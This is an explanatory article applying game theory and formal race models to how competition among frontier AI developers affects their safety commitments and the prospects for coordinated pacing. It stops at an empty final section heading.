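# How competitive pressure from rivals, customers, suppliers and new entrants affects cooperation and safety commitments among AI developers

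## How competition bears on cooperation between AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment. Many have also published safety commitments, promising to test, restrict, delay or stop a model under stated conditions. Keeping these commitments conflicts with competing whenever it takes time or money that a rival could spend on getting ahead. Economists have studied this problem in patent races and pollution, and since the mid-2010s researchers have applied the same methods to AI.

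The main worry is a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safety effort because the others do, until all of them are worse off than if they had all kept it up. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how one would start. A company spends less on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race. This worsens its rivals' expected places and gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. The companies end up in roughly the order they began in, but with more dangerous products. The paper, written when all three were at OpenAI, presents this as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a forecast.

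### What counts as cooperation

Askell and colleagues say that a company cooperates when it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects when it lets that investment fall below that level. Frontier developers in 2026 can cooperate in this sense in four ways. They can keep the safety commitments they have published and test each other's models. They can share threat information, for example by warning rivals about a new way of stealing or misusing a model. They can also practise pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than they could so that safety work keeps up.

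Some forms of cooperation put a company at a greater disadvantage than others. A company loses little by warning others about a new attack. Pacing, or deliberately slowing development, gives up the speed that companies compete on, so competition would probably weaken it first. A company can keep or loosen a safety commitment by itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its promise to pause. But a company that slows down alone mostly lets another take the lead, so the calls to slow down in September 2026 were for companies to do so together.

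Companies can agree not to cut safety to gain an advantage and still compete on research, products and price.

### Competitive pressure as a slope

Allan Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI Governance* that a high-stakes race makes every party more willing to cut corners on safety. Dafoe founded the research institute GovAI, whose profile of him, *Allan Dafoe*, lists him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He suggests thinking of competitive pressure as a slope, which is how much a developer's chance of winning changes when it puts slightly more effort into winning and its rival's effort stays the same. If P(x, y) is the developer's chance of winning when it puts in effort x and its rival puts in effort y, the pressure is ∂P/∂x.

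How much a developer can raise its chance of winning by skipping tests depends on its position in the race. Suppose, for illustration, that luck in research shifts the final gap between two developers by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of three months, and that skipping tests saves one month. If the two are level, skipping tests raises a developer's chance from 50 percent to about 63 percent. The same month adds only about a tenth of a percentage point for a developer nine months ahead, which would almost certainly win anyway, and about a quarter of a point for one nine months behind. Skipping tests also adds little when the outcome depends mostly on luck, whatever the developer's position.

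How much a developer rushes also depends on the value of winning and on how much of the expected harm falls on the developer itself. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of two evenly matched developers. Saving a month by skipping the tests is then worth 13 to a developer that does it. Suppose also that skipping the tests creates expected harm of 40, and that the developer bears a quarter of it, or 10, through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer will skip the tests because it still gains 3.

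In that calculation, the developer's gain of 13 came out of its rival's chances, so the two together gained nothing. The *contest* is the part of the incentive to hurry that comes from taking a prize from a rival. Of the 40 in harm, 30 fell on other people. The *hazard externality* is the part of that incentive that exists because a developer bears only some of the danger it creates. Making the developer bear all 40 would stop it from skipping the tests, and so would a nine-month lead, since the month would then be worth only about 0.1.

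Dafoe argues that externalities are not the whole problem, because a contest can destroy value even when every player bears all its own costs. In an all-pay auction, for example, each bidder pays their bid whether they win or lose, and two equal bidders for a prize worth 100 will on average spend 100 between them. Competition can also reward care, as it does when customers pay extra for safe cars.

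The objection still has some force. Drug companies also gain from being early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of their failures. In 2019 they judged all three to be weaker for AI, because buyers could hardly tell how safe a model was, few rules had been written for AI, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

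The pressure to move fast also depends on there being an advantage to being first. Late movers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and see the market more clearly. AI development may also have no endpoint, in which case developers compete to stay ahead, and the pressure lasts as long as the gap between them is small and being ahead is still an advantage.

### Where the pressure comes from

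In *The Five Competitive Forces That Shape Strategy* (2008), an update of a 1979 article, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argues that managers who watch only their rivals define competition too narrowly. Buyers, suppliers, new entrants and substitutes (different products that do the same job, as videoconferencing does for travel) can also take away part of an industry's profit.

Porter's five forces framework explains profit, so applying it to safety is an inference. On this view, the pressures that matter for AI developers come from rivals, buyers, suppliers and new entrants. A developer that could lose business or supplies because of any of them has more to gain from moving quickly and fewer resources to spend on safety. Substitutes, Porter's fifth force, fit under entrants because the most likely substitute for one developer's model is a newcomer's model. This is often an open-weight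 model, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with enough computing power can run it.

Porter argues that rivalry is most intense when competitors are numerous or roughly equal in size and power. One reason he gives is that without an industry leader, "practices desirable for the industry as a whole go unenforced", which bears directly on safety promises. He also warns that when companies all compete on the same attribute, one firm's gain is often another's loss.

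Buyers have leverage when they are few and large, when the products are similar, and when switching is cheap. They can force prices down or demand better quality, so customer pressure can either strengthen or weaken safeguards. Suppliers are powerful when they are more concentrated than the industry they sell to and nothing can replace what they sell. Chipmakers are the clearest example in AI, but Porter also counts labour as a supplier, so researchers whom a developer cannot easily replace have some of the same power. Established companies cut prices or invest more to deter new entrants, so the threat of entry affects them even if no one enters.

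For the Fortune column *How the OpenAI vs Google battle looks*, Colvin (2025) asked analysts at the research firms Forrester and Gartner how strong each competitive force is in AI. Colvin concluded in December 2025 that rivalry was strong and growing, supplier power was strong, buyer power was moderate to strong, the threat of substitutes was medium and growing, and the threat of entry was weak. These ratings are informed opinions and are not based on measurement. The weak rating for entry also depends on the column's choice to count DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, as substitutes rather than new entrants.

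The roles of rival and supplier have also begun to overlap. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes Google offering its AI chips to nearly 100 outside customers by November, and Nvidia, a major AI chip supplier, agreeing to buy Hugging Face, the platform where programmers share models. A developer may therefore buy its computing power from a competitor.

### Two developers, careful or hasty

Whether competitive pressure prevents cooperation depends on what a developer gets from each combination of its own choice and its rival's. For example, two developers might each have to choose between being careful and being hasty without knowing the other's choice. The figures below are invented, and each is the payoff to the developer making the choice.

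| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Be hasty** | 4, or 2.5 if the danger is shared | 2 |

In a simple model of two AI developers, one that expects its rival to take care gets 4 points by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If it expects its rival to hurry, it gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. Each developer gains one point by hurrying in either case, so both hurry and get 2, when they could both have had 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will keep a promise to take care still gains one point by breaking its own.

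Now suppose that the danger from a hasty release also falls on the developer that makes it, and cuts the 4 to 2.5. Against a careful rival, care is now better, 3 to 2.5. Against a hasty rival, haste is still better, 2 to 1. The right choice depends on p, the probability that the developer puts on its rival being careful:

- care earns 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- haste earns 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

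Being careful and hurrying are equally good choices for a developer when 1.5p = 1, where p is the probability that its rival will be careful. Being careful is therefore the better choice when the developer thinks this probability is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this an *assurance problem*, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both hurry, because in each case neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Two developers that would both prefer to be careful can still end up hurrying because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful.

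The example simplifies by assuming that the danger affects only one payoff. A hasty release could also harm the careful rival, which would lower the 1 and raise the confidence a developer needs that its rival will be careful. Two hasty developers would presumably create more danger than one, which would lower the 2 and reduce the confidence needed.

Journalists usually describe competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but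 a lab that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

Both parts of that description fit the assurance problem equally well, where two careful developers get 3 each and a lone careful developer gets 1. The assurance problem differs from the prisoner's dilemma in how a developer would behave if it knew for certain that all the others had slowed down. The petition does not settle that. The remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that pacing is "in everyone's interest" does not settle it either, because joint silence is also in both prisoners' interest in the prisoner's dilemma.

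Good evidence about what rivals are doing may be enough to solve an assurance problem, but a prisoner's dilemma needs a change in the payoffs. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can supply one. If developers face each other again with every new model, a company that breaks faith today can expect retaliation later, which reduces its payoff from 4 towards something like 2.5. Very fast progress would undo this, because a single leap could decide the race before anyone could retaliate.

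### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues name five factors that favor cooperation. The first is high trust, or confidence that others will cooperate, which is p in the example. The other four concern the payoffs. In the assurance version, the confidence a developer needs in order to cooperate falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if any one of these four changes by half a point in favor of cooperation.

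| Factor | In plain words | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Care by both is worth more | 3 becomes 3.5 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 1 becomes 1.5 |
| Low advantage | Being hasty alone gains less | 2.5 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Haste by both is worse | 2 becomes 1.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the same half-point changes nothing, since haste still pays whatever the rival does.

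Each source of pressure can be traced through the factors to a place in the table. A close rival raises the advantage of being hasty alone, which also lowers trust because each developer can see that the other is tempted. Customers who leave a slow developer increase its exposure. If customers pay more for safe products and less for unsafe ones, all four payoffs change in ways that favor cooperation. Liability and fines reduce the advantage of haste.

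Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that shows it expects cooperation gives others reason to expect it in return, and a visible loss of trust spreads in the same way. Openness about plans and conduct is therefore important. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, lists greater transparency as one of four strategies, along with communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, and incentives for meeting standards.

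Cooperation on safety has had mixed results in other industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties.

The two-choice model simplifies the problem in three ways, which the paper acknowledges. Companies can invest more or less in safety, with no clear line where cooperation ends. They may also underinvest by mistake because they misjudge the risk. Finally, a company often cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to an agreement. This last problem most weakens the case for expecting cooperation, because a developer that cannot observe how careful its rival is will struggle to reach two-thirds confidence that the rival will cooperate.

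### The frontier developers in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead the field. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, the first of three Gemini 4 models on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the newsletter writer thezvi, cites an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 leads that index at its maximum setting, and the leading models tie at 62 when it runs one setting lower. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which has merged with SpaceX, are close enough to count as rivals or entrants, depending on how those terms are defined. On the slope definition, the pressure to hurry should be close to its greatest when the leaders are nearly tied.

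## One-shot models of rivalry and entry

In the two-developer example, each company could only be careful or hasty. Most formal models of AI races also let a developer choose any level of care in between, and many let the number of developers vary. In a one-shot model, every developer chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. The modeller then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

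The percentages these models produce depend on inputs the modellers choose, so they are not forecasts. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions lead to a race to the bottom. Their results differ on whether more developers make a race more dangerous, a question that matters a good deal for policy.

### Skill against precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has four parts:

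- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

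The paper calls e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose full safety.

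More teams mean less safety because a team bears the extra danger it creates only when it wins, and with n teams it wins with probability 1/n, or one time in ten in a field of ten. The gain from getting slightly ahead stays the same however many teams there are.

Knowing more about capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

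| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the strong ones are careful and the weak ones take risks. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must be less careful than the leader by more than the gap in capability, Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to cut safety enough to overtake. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. A close race is dangerous in this model for the same reason that it steepens Dafoe's slope.

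Extra teams reduce the danger, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. Having no information is never more dangerous than either.

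Armstrong and colleagues' result and Askell and colleagues' advice that developers should be more transparent concern different information, although they seem to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when teams learn how capable a rival is, whereas trust depends on knowing how careful a rival is. A company could in principle publish its safety tests without revealing how far along its next model is, but the two are hard to separate in practice because rivals can also learn from a report on dangerous capabilities what the model can do.

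The information result also depends on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes this assumption for two competitors by letting luck affect who wins. In its model, public information leads competitors to cut more corners if they discover they are close, and fewer if they discover they are far apart. Public information was more dangerous than private information only when small leads decided the race, and it was often safer when small leads mattered less.

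### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Armstrong and colleagues assigned each team's capability at random. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give firms resources that they can spend on speed or safety, but not both. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

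In one model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the pool towards speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of doom once somebody has reached AGI goes up.

A much simpler model than the paper's, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose n identical firms each put a share z of their resources into speed. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the total speed, and if it is first, the chance of disaster equals its z. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if another firm does. After a disaster, every firm gets −1, whichever firm caused it. In equilibrium, each firm chooses z = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

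| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

Total resources are the same in every row. As in the earlier model, a firm with many rivals is less likely to be the one whose haste matters, so it has less reason to be careful.

The last column illustrates the paper's finding that there is a critical number of firms. Firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer of them than this, but when there are more, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. In the sketch the critical number is three. With five firms, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI, which would give it a payoff of 0. But if one firm quits, the other four keep racing, with a 27 percent chance of a disaster that would harm it too. Quitting is worth −0.27 to the firm and staying is worth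 −0.14, so it stays.

Dziuda gave the same reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such executives may sincerely want regulation, since a common rule would relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. The model shows that this behaviour can be rational, but not that any particular executive reasons this way.

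In the paper's model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as capability, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. This is probably because of how firms value delay. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, and a well-funded firm can work carefully and still reach it soon. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have some reason to hold back, since delay postpones the loss, but holding back achieves less when extra resources bring AGI closer anyway.

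### What the model implies for policy

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare, but only in some environments. Limits on computing power, for example, should reduce the danger in a crowded race but could increase it when only a few firms are left. Dziuda suggests combining measures that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

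Credible commitments matter most for the safety promises that developers publish. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the two-firm sketch, if one firm commits to spending 10 percent on speed instead of 20, the rival's best reply falls from 20 percent to about 15, and the chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to 13. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38.

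The rival gains much more, which may make firms reluctant to go first. The promise is also hard to keep, because once the rival has slowed to 15 percent, the firm that promised would do best by going back up to about 18. A rival that foresees this has no reason to slow down, so a promise that a company can quietly revise should have little of this effect.

A government-backed developer that puts safety first could help in a similar way. UChicago Harris describes it as a safer route to AGI and a reason for private competitors to be more cautious. The benefit depends on the public project staying cautious when it falls behind, which a government worried about foreign rivals may not allow.

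### When two rivals are worse than five

A year earlier, one of the three authors had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes each more careful.

In this model, each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold. If any developer crosses it, everyone loses 1. Otherwise developers compete for a prize worth π, and a parameter α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology. When risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is:

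1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

With α = 3 and π = 0.1, meaning that the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent for two developers, 6.1 percent for three and 4.5 percent for five. It ensures only that no developer gains from a small deviation from the equilibrium. With five developers, one could still gain from being much more reckless, and ruling that out too raises the risk to about 4.7 percent, which is still the lowest of the three. The contest parameter α affects the risk far more than the number of developers does. Raising it to 30 increases the risk with two developers from 6.7 to 42 percent.

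The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whose mistakes can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can, so a team with many rivals will probably never face the consequences of its own haste. In Polborn's model, any developer can trigger the catastrophe, winner or not, so each is fully exposed to the risk it adds, however many rivals it has. A small advance is also less likely to put a developer ahead of four rivals than of one, so it has less to gain from recklessness.

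Mergers that reduce five developers to two lower the danger in the sketch above but raise it in Polborn's model, though a single developer is safest in both.

Polborn's result offers limited reassurance about new entrants, because Polborn adds developers while holding fixed how much the most eager one wants to win. In the model, that developer sets the level of risk for everyone, because any developer more careful than the most reckless one can loosen its restrictions without adding to the danger. A real entrant might be more eager to win than anyone already in the race, and then everyone's restrictions would loosen.

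The assumption that only the winner is dangerous fits a single decisive breakthrough better than a market in which several developers sell models of similar ability, any of which could help an attacker or escape its operator's control. Emery and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the loser. Losers tend to be the weaker developers, which cut more corners, and each developer is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

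### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also models when developers release a product, using two firms that can each release in either of two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and two firms that enter together split the market. An unsafe product causes harm once, costs the firm a liability of L, and then leaves the market. A firm that waits can use the first period for testing. If it later enters against a safe product, the first mover keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market.

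Take λ = 0.2 and L = 4.5. A firm alone on the market that releases without testing expects to lose 0.1 in the first period, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1. Suppose also that testing would catch every fault, that the two technologies' risks have a correlation of 0.5, and that both periods count equally. The paper's formulas then give each firm these payoffs over the two periods:

| First mover keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Release early alone | Wait alone |
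|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 55% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The two firms together always do best if both wait. At 70 percent, though, each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 percent, a firm wants to release early only if its rival does, which is an assurance problem. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out. At 55 percent, both firms wait. How strongly customers stick with the first product can therefore determine which game two developers face.

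Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI. User data improves later models, a better internal model speeds up programming, and customers find it costly to switch. They also find that a race is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, because if one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too. Each firm can then expect a competitor in the second period, so it has more reason to secure customers early.

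Liability alone does not stop competing firms from releasing too early. In their model, liability gives a single firm the right incentives when L = D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is what consumers gain for each unit of profit. If D is 9 and C is 1, the right liability is 4.5. Yet with those numbers two firms still release too early when the first mover keeps 70 percent, because liability makes firms account for the harm but does not remove the advantage of releasing first. The authors favor reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity between systems, but they doubt that governments have good tools for either. They think direct regulation based on risk, like the EU's AI Act, may be warranted.

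Competition can also cause too little early release. When tests miss many faults and the two technologies are similar, each firm would rather learn from the other's release whether the product is safe. Only one firm may then release early, or neither may, even when their joint profit would be highest if both did. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, the outcome shifts from premature release to too little release, and eventually the risk is so high that neither firm should release.

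"Too little" here means too little for the firms' joint profit. If a disaster would greatly harm society, welfare in the model is generally highest when neither firm releases in the first period, so this kind of waiting can help the public. The paper also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. That is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for an open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall once people have copied it.

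### Ord's doubt about a full race to the bottom

According to the AI-generated abstract of *AI races*, an unpublished note by the philosopher Toby Ord, an equilibrium with very little safety is unlikely because every party has better alternatives. For example, the labs could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the problem, such as publishing safety research.

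Better alternatives do exist in these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose there are two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the winner could take every precaution, and each team's expected payoff before the toss would be 0.5.

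After the coin toss, the losing team expects a payoff of 0. If it secretly rejoins the race with a safety level of about 0.82 while its rival keeps to full safety, it wins two times in three and expects 0.54. The coin toss therefore works only if someone can detect and punish cheating. As in a prisoner's dilemma, companies may not reach a better deal even if one exists. An entrant that took no part in the toss would have the same temptation to race as the loser.

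Ord's conclusion could also hold without any agreement if racing were bad enough for the racer. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two such cases. Pausing is best whatever the rival does if building AI is certain to end in disaster, and it can also be best if a loser's AI could cause the disaster too. Polborn's model casts doubt on the second case. Any developer in the model can cause the catastrophe, but it is still an equilibrium for everyone to be fully reckless, because once one developer has dropped all restrictions, the others can't prevent the catastrophe by showing restraint.

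The models partly support Ord, because developers in them often stop well short of abandoning safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up all precautions only when skill hardly matters, and in Polborn's, developers are certain to do so only when a slightly stronger technology is almost sure to win. But the 42 percent risk in Polborn's two-developer case arises in an equilibrium where both developers still hold back.

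Ord's suggestion about publishing safety research is easier to carry out than the lottery because no company has to leave the race. A company that shares a safety method loses little speed, and one that breaks the agreement by keeping a method secret gains little over its rivals, unless the method also makes its products more attractive to customers.

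## Dynamic and calibrated models of mutual restraint

In a one-shot model, no developer can punish a rival for speeding up or reward one for slowing down. Real developers, however, release new AI models every few months and respond to each other's releases. Two working papers from autumn 2026 add time to the analysis. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other continuously. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers and quantifies it in months and probabilities. The papers reach different conclusions about whether companies could slow down together without government involvement.

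### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia wrote their paper soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026. They ask when firms that care only about profit would choose a safe pace. Their model works as follows:

- At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress.
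- A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1.
- There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.
- A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

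Pacing here means moving at speed g, exactly along the threshold. If development pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up, because the risk comes from how capable the leading firm already is.

Suppose that two firms start level on the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ a year. A stream of profit that grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) times today's annual profit, where r is the discount rate. If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no danger, so each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so each is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

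r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If racing together adds 10 percent a year to both firms' profits (α − β = 0.10) and safety advances at half the racing speed (g = 0.5), pacing lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points. Pacing is worthwhile when the hazard is at least 5 percent a year.

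The cutoff rises with the profit growth that racing brings. If racing doubled profits every year, the hazard would have to reach about 35 percent a year before pacing became worthwhile, although the model would then also require an implausibly high discount rate.

Below the cutoff, no agreement to pace can last, because either firm can get at least the joint-racing payoff by racing. At or above the cutoff, two firms that see each other's progress can sustain pacing. If one speeds up, the other responds immediately, and the resulting joint race is worth no more to the first firm than the pacing it abandoned.

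### When racing stops being an equilibrium

A hazard above 5 percent makes joint pacing possible in this example, but racing can remain an equilibrium too. If a leading firm slows to the safe pace while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress keeps cutting into the leader's profit as before. Racing therefore remains the leader's best reply until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

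With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, this higher cutoff is 15 percent a year. The table uses these invented figures and a discount rate of 12 percent. Its values are multiples of the firm's current annual profit. The column for pacing alone applies to a leader so far ahead that its rival will not soon catch up.

| Hazard a year | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces alone | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
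| 3% | 14.3 | 20.0 | 5.9 | Only racing |
| 10% | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 14.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | Only pacing |

At 3 percent, both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and more trust between them would change nothing. The payoffs include only the firms' lost profits, so both can be content to race even when the public would find the danger intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses.

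At 10 percent, they face an assurance problem. Both would rather pace, but neither wants to do so if its rival never will. A leader can test its rival by pacing until the rival catches up. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the leader loses about 1.5 percent of its value if the rival then races on. By the paper's formulas, it gains about 7 percent if the rival paces too. The test is worth making if the leader sees more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will reciprocate. This threshold is far below the two-thirds in the simple two-choice example because a firm that can resume racing risks much less by going first.

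At 20 percent, a threat to race forever is no longer believable. If two firms are level and one pauses, the other becomes the leader, and a leader now gains by slowing down even if it expects nothing in return. Either firm can therefore pause first and rely on its rival to slow down, because the rival wants to survive.

Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier by lowering both cutoffs. In the example, the cutoffs would fall to 1 and 3 percent if safety advanced at 90 percent of racing speed. But the model assumes that safety advances at the same rate however little the firms spend on it, so it leaves out the cuts in safety effort that drive a race to the bottom.

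Pacing also depends on where the firms start. When capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime. When pacing does work, the leader has to let its rival catch up, which a company might find hard to accept. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, studied a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They found that when the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

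Cooperation between firms is also not always safe. At a hazard of 10 percent in the table, the firms could earn more by taking turns than by pacing, with one racing past the threshold while the other waited. The threat of an all-out race would sustain this arrangement, just as it can sustain pacing.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Companies often have internal models that their rivals know nothing about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and keeps it because the rival cannot go faster than full speed. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of racing.

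Between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same invented figures, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard a year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.5 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 10% | 7.7 years |

If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, each limit would be a tenth as long. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely high enough to justify pacing. Two firms may then both prefer pacing but be unable to sustain it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is above the higher cutoff, they can sustain pacing however long the lag.

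Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside body such as the testing organization METR that tracks a company's internal research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, however, found that learning a rival's capability could make a close race more dangerous. In their one-shot model, the information affects only how hard each side competes, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to catch and punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also know from the start that they are level, so they cannot be alarmed by learning that the race is close.

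The extension treats a hidden model as harmless until its release, so it leaves out accidents during testing and internal use. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, covers a harsher case in which a firm that stops cannot start again. In that case, when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

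### A race between three developers

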